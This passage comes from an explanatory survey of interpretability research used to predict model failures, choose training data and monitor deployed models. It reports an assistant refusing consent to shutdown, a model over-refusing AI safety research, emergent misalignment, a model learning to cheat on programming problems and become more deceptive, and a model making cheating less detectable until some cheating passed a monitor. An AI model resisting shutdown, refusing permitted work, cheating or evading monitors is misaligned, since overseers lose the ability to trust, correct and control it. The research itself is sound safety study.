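On the badly nested strings, the effect of ablation depended on the kind of head. Some heads always give extra weight to the positions that break the nesting rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less after ablation, which is consistent with the heads helping to carry it out. Other heads give extra weight either to those positions or to the rest, depending on how the string ends. Models with these heads followed the rule more after ablation, so the heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence was good evidence that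 a model would follow it. The researchers conjecture that such heads are a by-product of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their method to studies in genetics that link red hair to a different tolerance for painkillers, which a doctor could use without assuming that dyeing a patient's hair would change the patient's tolerance.

The reversal depends on how the researchers classified the heads. It appeared when they used the heads' behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have. When they used behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either kind of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that change sides on familiar strings behaved like the other kind on unfamiliar ones. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads made almost no difference either way.

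Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can predict a model's behaviour from a pattern that does not cause it. They need a reason to expect the pattern and the behaviour to occur together in the next model too. Li and colleagues could establish this by checking many similar models. A developer with one new model has no such set to check, so a causal account might be the best substitute.

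### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested that substitute on a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by predicting whether its answer to each new question was correct. This is a more practical problem than the bracket task, where anyone who suspects the two rules can check by typing ")(". Someone who asks a model a real question usually doesn't have the answer to check it against.

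One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that models work out whether the right name came first or second, and then use that position to pick the name. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still computing the position on a new prompt:

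1. They collect familiar prompts that the model completes correctly.
2. They find the part of the activations that holds the position. An algorithm searches for a set of directions, Q, such that swapping the activations along Q between two prompts changes the answer in the way the account predicts.
3. They take that part from the new prompt and insert it into a familiar one. If the model completed the new prompt with the first name, then a familiar prompt about Alice and Bob should now produce "Alice", even if its right answer was "Bob".
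4. They repeat this with k familiar prompts and use the share of successes as the score. A low score suggests that the model did not reach its answer in the usual way, and so probably got it wrong.

The swap in the second and third steps is

h' = (I − QᵀQ) h_familiar + QᵀQ h_new

which keeps everything about the familiar prompt except the position.

Their other method, value probing, takes less compute because it doesn't require running the model k more times. They train a small classifier on familiar prompts to read the position from the same part of the activations. For a new prompt, they use the classifier's highest probability as the score. If the activations lie between "first" and "second", or far from both, the probability should be low and they predict an error. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

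The other tasks were checking whether a price lies in a given range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction in a test called UnlearnHP. For each task, the researchers made two changes to the prompts that should not affect the right answer but did lower the model's accuracy. They compared their methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. These are some of the AUROC scores:

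| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, in a different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, in a different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, with longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

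Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and on average it improved AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was usually worse, and for names in a different language it scored 0.61, below plain confidence. Tests on familiar data are a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. For example, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 on prices in the usual format, better than counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed.

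Within one model, activations that help produce an answer were generally more reliable predictors of whether it was correct than activations that merely correlate with success. But some activations in earlier layers strongly affected the answer and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not its final answer is correct.

The method also requires knowing how the model does the task. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers knew only how models handle the multiple-choice format, and their methods did no better than confidence scores on questions in the usual format. They also did not test an obvious black-box alternative, asking the same question in several wordings to see whether the answer changes. So the study shows that causal features outperform other internal features and confidence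 scores, but not that looking inside the model was necessary.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that testers would never see one, even with the right kind of input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probabilities of such failures without waiting for one to happen. In symbols, they wanted

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D

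where D is a precisely defined source of inputs, M(x) is the model's output, and C is 1 if the output is of the unwanted kind.

The researchers tested models of one, two and four layers. The unwanted output in each test was a single token with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be of much use.

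One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely, samples mostly from those, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of an input under D and q(x) its probability under the altered source, then

Pr[M(x) = t] = average over x from q of (p(x) / q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]

where t is the target token and the last factor is 1 when the model outputs it and 0 otherwise. An input that the altered source produces 10,000 times as often as D therefore counts for only a ten-thousandth of a hit.

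The other approach extrapolates from activations without having to find an input that triggers the output. In its better version, the researchers record the model's final activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs, split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combine every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

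Importance sampling outperformed the methods based on activations. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that understanding a model will predict its rare failures, because importance sampling is essentially red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, plus a calculation of probability. Wu and Hilton still think that methods based on activations are worth developing because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a signal that testers can't guess would pose a similar problem.

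Importance sampling also won partly because of how the methods were scored. For the rarest tokens, the search often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero, which the scoring formula could not handle. Wu and Hilton fixed this by adjusting every method's estimates to fit the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice, and propose a score that accepts zeros. They also introduce an estimator that works on activations and breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For instance, if an activation has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of seven thresholds on the way to the unwanted output, the output has a probability of one in ten million.

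Parulekar and Liu's estimator often beat the strongest earlier method when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might well prefer that bias. Parulekar and Liu's models were again only one to four layers deep, so in nearly two years researchers had improved the methods without moving to larger models.

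The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has moved to simpler networks. Hilton explains why in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. ARC conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that exploits the network's structure should do at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network without attention. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains the method, which follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers and never runs the network on an actual input. The method clearly outperforms sampling when the layers are wide. However, these networks have random weights and are untrained.

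*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's eventual goal, which is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This would require a formal test for catastrophe and an estimator that the model could not fool. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director calls the group's agenda "an ambitious bet".

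### Proving how accurate a model is

For some uses, a developer might want a proof because an estimate can be wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how a model works to derive proofs about its performance. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

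Anyone can prove the accuracy of such a model by running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. A larger model has too many possible inputs for this, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs based on how the model works. They found that the model's attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, and then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the answer.

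A proof in this style is a calculation on the model's weights that returns a number b, together with an argument that

b ≤ the model's true accuracy

for any model of this design. One proof uses the fact that the attention head and the path around it make separate contributions to the answer. This lets the researchers check only inputs with at most three different numbers, because if the model gets all the relevant ones right, it must get the more varied inputs right too. Shorter proofs also use the attention pattern and replace large tables of numbers with simple approximations. Wherever the researchers don't understand a part of the model, they have to assume that it does as much damage as possible.

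| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the model's structure thus cut the work by a factor of about four million while losing less than five percentage points of accuracy. Cutting the work further lost much more accuracy. The bounds were tighter for models that fitted the simplified account better, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations, because a good explanation should yield a short proof of a tight bound.

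Worst-case assumptions make the method hard to extend. Suppose a researcher approximates several matrices, and each approximation is slightly off. In the real model, the errors mostly cancel or stay small. But a proof has to allow for all of them reinforcing one another, unless the researcher can explain why they don't. In one of the attempts by Gross and colleagues, this allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In a model with many layers, this can happen in many more places.

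Writing each proof by hand was another obstacle. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to avoid this in principle with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories and obtained meaningful bounds for single layers of a certain type, but not for the whole model. They state that the procedure is not yet practical for large models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a narrower guarantee that a finding about a model's attention, such as which tokens receive the most weight, holds for every small change to one input within a set limit. This helps to check an explanation, but a truly unfamiliar input would lie outside the limit.

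Even a successful proof of average accuracy applies only to the inputs it averages over. A bound of 95.3% on the number task allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, so a user who happened to send mostly those could get mostly wrong answers. For a chatbot, nobody can write down the distribution of future conversations that such a proof would have to average over.

### Larger models and real decisions

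The most direct test on stronger models is a contest proposed in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). It would use leading entries from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for models that solve olympiad problems. Contestants would receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as different side lengths for a triangle. They would then predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The contest would include 180 problems, half of them never published, and at least eight models. The 30 test problems would stay on the organisers' servers.

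The organisers' first attempts show how hard this is. On a model with eight billion parameters, a probe predicted the outcome correctly 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the probe may be no better than guessing, and their ranking could easily change. Both are also weak baselines because, unlike the method Huang and colleagues used, neither drew on an account of how the model solves the problem.

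The organisers argue that a laboratory or school choosing among models with similar scores could use such predictions to find the reliable one. But they get the contest's correct answers by running the models on changed versions of each problem, which they generate from templates. Anyone with the same templates could do this, and would learn more than from a prediction that is right 69% of the time. Predicting from internals would be worth the effort where nobody can write the new versions or mark the answers. The organisers acknowledge that they are assuming a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not reveal whether its solution is robust.

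None of these studies reports that anyone released, withheld or restricted a model because of a prediction from its internals. Most of them studied models that nobody planned to release, such as a bracket checker. Huang and colleagues come closest to a usable product. A company could have a person check answers with low scores, and Huang and colleagues suggest medical records as one area where errors have serious consequences. This would change how people use a model's answers without changing the model, but it remains a proposal.

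A developer could also use internals to decide what to test. Lee and colleagues suggest building a set of difficult tests before release, based on how a model handles ordinary inputs. In one small example, recounted by Li and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a model's attention patterns during a counting task, predicted a particular way it would fail, and built a "visual illusion" to test the prediction. A developer who found a serious fault this way could delay a release because of the failed test, without trusting the explanation that led to it.

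## Experiments that use explanations to choose data and training methods

Developers can also act on an explanation before there is a finished model to test or edit. If they know which examples teach a model a bad habit, they can leave those examples out, and if they know why a training method encourages the habit, they can change the method.

In these experiments, researchers can also answer the hardest question of the decision test by training one model with the help of an explanation and another without it.

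### Estimating the effect of one training example

Researchers can find out what an example contributed to a model by training again without it, but this is far too slow to repeat for every example. Instead, they estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced to modern machine learning.

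Let L(z) be the model's loss on an example z, a number that is high when the model predicts z badly. Training chooses the weights that make the average loss over n examples as low as possible. Now suppose z counted for slightly more in that average. The best weights would shift a little, and so would the loss on a test example. The rate at which the test loss changes is

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

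- ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss on z changes as each weight changes. ∇L(test) is the same list for the test example, and ᵀ lays it on its side so that the product is a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows for the resistance of the other examples. Weights hardly move in a direction that would quickly raise the loss on everything else.

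A negative influence means that giving z more weight would lower the test loss, so z is helpful. Removing z from the n training examples changes the test loss by about −1/n times its influence. With 10,000 training examples and an influence of −5, removing z would raise the test loss by about 0.0005.

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a neural network. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights also has a billion billion entries, so Koh and Liang computed only its products with particular vectors and never built the full table. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

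Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with blocks built from much smaller tables. They also ignored the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the training text. Leaving out attention moderately reduces accuracy. On a very small model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 0.52 without the attention layers and 0.61 with them.

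In one example from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant says that it does not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared words with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. This suggests that the larger model was drawing on stories about wanting to survive, though it doesn't prove that removing those stories would change the reply. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions, the method used to rank the texts, poorly predict the effects of retraining a neural network. The method is better at describing small adjustments near a model's existing weights.

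### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

A ranking of examples can still be useful when the individual estimates are rough, as long as it puts the harmful ones near the bottom. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, tested this on robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. A robot can imitate people accurately and still drop things, so they estimated each demonstration's influence on success instead of on the loss:

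1. They train the robot's controller on all the demonstrations.
2. They let it attempt the task 25 to 100 times and record each success or failure.
3. For every action in those attempts, they use the influence formula to estimate how much each demonstration made that action more likely.
4. They add up the estimates, counting successful attempts as +1 and failed ones as −1. A demonstration with a low total mostly encouraged actions that ended in failure.
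5. They remove the lowest-ranked demonstrations and train again.

On a simulated task for two robot arms, a controller trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations succeeded more often than the published version of the same design, which was more than ten times as large. (This result came from a variant that also penalised demonstrations with erratic influence scores.)

The experiments on a real robot arm show more clearly what the method contributes. In one, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up, and the robot learned only to slide. When the researchers made a hidden change to the bin's weight distribution, sliding failed every time. After they used the influence scores to remove demonstrations, the robot picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts. One competing method,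 which learns the difference between successful and failed attempts, could not be used because there were no successes. Another, which scores demonstrations for quality without using the robot's own attempts, gave higher scores to the sliding demonstrations, which were smooth but useless.

In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and it had learned to choose its movement partly by the colour of the background. Removing some demonstrations raised its success rate from 44% (11 of 25 attempts) to 84% (21 of 25). With so few attempts, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

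This is one of the better results for the decision test because the choice of demonstrations was open, the team trained controllers both ways, and several easier selection methods did worse. But an engineer who had watched the bin slide and fail could have removed the sliding demonstrations by hand. The researchers tried sorting demonstrations by the known strategy, and it worked about as well. Influence scores are therefore most useful when nobody knows what the bad demonstrations have in common. They take about as much computation as training the controller, and they don't always help. On another simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse.

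### Scoring a dataset for a trait

Influence functions need a test example on which the behaviour has already appeared. A developer about to train a chatbot may have a vaguer question, such as whether the data will make it flatter people. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed checking this with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice.

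Chen and colleagues find a persona vector, v, by the same subtraction that gives a refusal direction, comparing a model told to show a trait with the same model told to suppress it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual AI mind, they showed that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that training on narrow data produces.

To score a training example with prompt x and reply y, they first have the untrained model write its own reply, y′, and then compute

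score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a stands for the activations at one layer. The score is high if the example's reply expresses the trait more strongly than the model's own reply. Subtracting the model's own reply matters because an example can teach little if the model would have answered that way anyway. The average score over a dataset predicts how training on it will shift the trait, and it can be computed before training.

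Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed that this score is a simplified influence function. They replaced the test loss in the formula with the strength of the trait's direction, and called the result concept influence. If one then pretends that the Hessian does nothing and ignores how weights connect the two examples, what remains is approximately the score above. An even simpler version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own reply. The simplifications save a lot of time:

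| Method | What it estimates | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | v · a(x, y) | 57 |
| Projection difference (the score above) | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | 142 |
| Influence function | Effect on the loss for a test reply | 1,161 |
| Concept influence | Effect on the trait in a test reply | 1,170 |

At these speeds, the vector filter would take about 16 hours to process a million examples, and an influence function would take 13 days plus the time to approximate the Hessian.

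To test the predictions, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets in which half the examples were bad: insecure code, harmful medical advice, offensive opinions and faulty solutions to maths problems. They ranked the examples with each method, removed those with the highest scores, and retrained. This substantially reduced malicious replies on every dataset, while training only on the highest-ranked examples increased them. Training on the full set of insecure code gave a malice score of about 1 out of 100, and training on only its highest-ranked examples gave scores around ten times as high.

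The quick methods did better than ordinary influence functions on the medical advice and the opinions. They were much less reliable on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum presumably doesn't look malicious inside the model, even if training on thousands of wrong sums makes the model worse. The slower methods did better on these mistakes because they estimate the effect of training on an example, while the quick ones only measure how the example looks inside the model before training.

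The team also tried real data, a public collection of conversations, 2 to 3% of them toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with a malice score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in malice may come from using less data, since both scores rose with the amount of data. The experiment also compared attribution methods with each other, whereas the obvious alternative is to have a language model read every conversation and flag the toxic ones, which it should be good at.

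A persona vector would be most valuable for data that look harmless, as in subliminal learning. There, a "teacher" model with some trait writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained only on the numbers picks up the trait. Nothing in the numbers would trigger a text filter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that training on them steadily pushed the student's activations towards the teacher's trait direction, while training on numbers from an ordinary teacher hardly did. But the researchers measured the student during training, so the experiment doesn't show that a score computed beforehand would have flagged the numbers.

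Persona vectors can also be unnecessary. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used them to sort about fifty traits in each of two models by whether the model shows the trait by default or only when steered, which took about 13 hours of processor time per trait. Scoring the model's ordinary replies to 20 to 40 prompts gave the same label for 92.5% of the traits in one model and 88.5% in the other.

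### Forecasting what preference data will teach

Persona vectors require someone to name the trait first. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for traits nobody had named. They studied Dolci, a public dataset of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Training on these pairs makes a model more likely to write replies like the preferred ones.

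The researchers grouped SAE features that tend to be active together, and measured how much more often each group appeared in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. To test the predictions these measurements gave, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and compared its replies before and after. Across groups of features, the predictions matched the actual changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker (R² of 0.58), partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

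One prediction was that training on Dolci would make the model less safe, because in some of its pairs the preferred reply complied with an unsafe request. After training, the model did score lower on safety, and it followed dangerous requests that it had previously refused, though it added disclaimers. It also became more willing to go along with users' speculative theories of physics.

A developer could have discovered the drop in safety by running a standard safety test after training. The forecast is useful because it comes earlier and identifies the pairs to remove. It may not require an SAE, since a language model could also read a sample of pairs and summarise how the preferred replies differ.

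### A warning sign that tests missed

The insecure code in Kowal's experiments comes from a discovery that Betley and colleagues made in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause at OpenAI by comparing the model's activations before and after such training:

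1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that brought out the malicious answers, and recorded which of 2.1 million SAE features were active.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They steered the original model towards each of these features and the misaligned models away from it, and selected the ten that changed the behaviour most.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten.

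The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the toxic persona. Several others responded to sarcasm. The likely explanation is that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that playing one was an easy way to produce bad code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later found similar features in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). When they searched a million web documents for the source, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

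When OpenAI trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the models showed misalignment in its test only when at least 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who monitored the feature would have had a reason to inspect a dataset that they would have accepted based on the test alone.

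The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model also scored zero on the same test, although other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

So the feature gave evidence that one black-box test did not, though another black-box method might have worked. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a monitor that checks training data. The main part of this monitor reliably detected all the datasets Anthropic tested from published research on emergent misalignment. Checking the data directly may therefore be enough when the bad examples are recognisable as bad.

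Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and which prompts triggered it, and training had been short. When they ranked features using only the training data, without those prompts, the toxic persona feature still came in the top 100, but somebody would then have had to recognise it.

### Keeping a trait out during training

If developers can't remove the bad examples, they may be able to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson from them. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks an unwanted concept during fine-tuning. The researchers find the concept's directions, for instance with an SAE whose features people have labelled, and remove them from the activations at every training step. The model can't use those directions to get its training answers right, so training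 should do little to strengthen them. After training, the researchers stop removing the directions and use the model normally.

According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. But each model needs its own SAE, and people have to interpret the SAE's features.

A much easier method is inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as a request for insecure code, and they remove it afterwards. The model then learns to write insecure code when asked, instead of becoming a model that always writes it. The same paper reports that this reduced emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) notes that the method requires only changes to the prompts.

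*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in nine experiments, each with one trait the model should learn and one it should not. In one, the model was supposed to learn to answer in French from data that also contained reckless advice about extreme sports. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than both inoculation prompting and preventative steering, a method from Chen and colleagues that adds a persona vector during training so that the model doesn't need to develop the trait itself. The margins of error were wide, and the results varied a lot between experiments.

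The third question of the decision test therefore has a discouraging answer for CAFT, because inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to the prompt, works about as well. Anthropic used inoculation prompting as a backup safeguard in training Claude Mythos Preview. But it can leave bad behaviour that standard tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The models behaved well in standard tests but badly when a prompt mentioned teaching. Inoculation prompting also works poorly when a model refuses or is unable to show the bad behaviour on request. In three experiments of this kind, CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting, and preventative steering succeeded in two.

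### Designs credited to interpretability

Explanations can also influence the design of a network before anyone trains it. Potts gives several examples in reply to critics who believe interpretability has not improved AI. One is the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In his account, this discovery led to two better state space models, H3 and BASED. A state space model keeps a running summary of fixed size as it reads, instead of looking back at every earlier word, so it is naturally weak at exact copying. Another example is register tokens, which are extra blank tokens added to an image model's input to give it working space. Potts also mentions a 2013 study by Zeiler and Fergus, who used an attribution method to find what was then a leading image classifier.

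The decision in these cases was clearly open, and it was not about repairing a finished model. We can only guess what the designers would have done without the finding, since nobody gave it to one team and withheld it from another. An easier route to H3 and BASED is also conceivable, since engineers can find out that a model copies badly by giving it a passage with a repeated phrase and checking how it continues. But induction heads explain why copying matters in a language model and what a replacement would have to do, which may have saved a lot of trial and error.

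Potts's list also depends on a broad definition of interpretability. He includes informal studies of how attention behaves, which engineers might do without calling them interpretability. He argues that these studies count, and that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn. If so, interpretability deserves much of the credit for modern AI, but this is little evidence of whether the specialised tools that critics have in mind are useful.

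Success stories also don't show how common success is. In 2024, Mosbach and colleagues studied how other researchers cite interpretability papers. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, most of the citations are for ideas and don't credit the paper with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Citations are an imperfect measure, because companies don't publish all their design decisions and researchers may absorb an idea without citing it. But the pattern fits the reviews from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

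### When a detector becomes a training target

A developer who has a good detector for a bad trait will be tempted to use it in training. The simplest way is to subtract the detector's score from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s is the detector's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model can earn more of this reward by giving up the trait or, as Nanda warned, by keeping it in a form that the detector doesn't recognise. Either way the score falls, so a low score no longer tells the developer which has happened. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

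Anthropic's risk report describes a small demonstration, though with a monitor that reads transcripts rather than activations. Researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview examples of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and asked the model to make them less noticeable. With one attempt, the detection rate fell by 1 to 60%, but the monitor still raised a serious alarm about every type of cheating. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the types got past the monitor. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against the monitor, but a company that did would be giving its model something similar to those 50 attempts.

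In the earlier example, an audit before release caught 70% of flaws, and a clean result lowered the chance of a flaw from 10% to 3.4%. Suppose the developer responds to every alarm by training the model against the audit until it passes, and that this removes half of the flaws the audit caught and hides the other half. Every model now gets a clean result, and 6.5% of them are flawed. That is fewer than the original 10%, but a model with a clean result is almost twice as likely to be flawed as before. In the units of that example, this plan is worth 12.2, less than the 14.1 from holding back the models that set off the alarm. Training against the audit is the better plan only if it removes, rather than hides, more than about 73% of the flaws that the audit catches.

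Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that read activations or the chain of thought. It reports two exceptions for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the model's training data came from older models' transcripts, which filters with access to the chain of thought had selected. A technical error also let the reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, mainly in office work and tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but says it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

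Bhalla and colleagues argue for using interpretability during training anyway. Ordinary training already rewards many things nobody intended, because a single number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, style and everything else the raters happened to like. If flattery is more common in the preferred replies, the model will learn to flatter. A developer who refuses to use a flattery detector in training leaves this pressure uncorrected.

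They tested the idea on formatting, since training on Dolci makes a model overuse bold type, emojis, tables and dashes. The two most effective remedies were leaving the offending words and symbols out of training and subtracting a detector's score from the reward. With the second, the model generally stayed as accurate as before. In another test, they rewrote 5% of the training data to mention goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers on one set of tasks. Penalising the trait greatly reduced this too.

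Anyone can count the emojis or goblins in a reply, so developers would notice if the model had only learned to fool the detector. With deception, the detector may be the only evidence. The disagreement over training against detectors is therefore narrower than it looks, since the practice is reasonable if developers can still check the behaviour independently and reckless if they can't.

The type of training also matters. When developers use a persona vector to filter text that people wrote years ago, the text can't adapt to the filter, although the filter can still miss some of what it should catch. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the replies that the detector scores, and it gets better at whatever earns the reward.

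Anthropic does let its monitors influence training indirectly. When a monitor or an audit finds a problem, researchers build a small separate test that reproduces it and use that test to try out remedies. They take the data for the remedies from a third source and don't use the original monitor to judge the attempts, much as teachers keep exam questions separate from practice questions.

For subtler problems, Anthropic also requires an explanation before it changes the data. One of its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Researchers traced this to an imbalance between sets of training data, which had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style, and they showed that the style itself affected how often it refused. They corrected the imbalance without training the model on any safety research. They based this decision about a commercial model's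 data on an explanation, though measuring refusals for prompts in different styles doesn't require access to activations. Anthropic has deliberately left some other behaviours alone, including whistleblowing, because it had not done enough work to find their cause.

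## Monitors that read activations in deployed products

Training doesn't make a model refuse every harmful request, so companies also screen conversations in deployed products. Many use a text classifier, a second language model that classifies each conversation as harmful or not. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first.

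A probe avoids most of that cost because the model has already computed the activations while processing the conversation. The only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example of a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. For every token, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes

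2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A small text classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Most of these monitors are designed to detect people misusing a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack. They are easier to build than deception probes because experts can usually label a harmful request by reading it, without determining what the model believes. They also don't depend on the model's written reasoning, which has become harder to monitor in some recent models.

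### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of harmful conversations (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. A million conversations include 100 harmful ones. The probe flags 90 of these, along with 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

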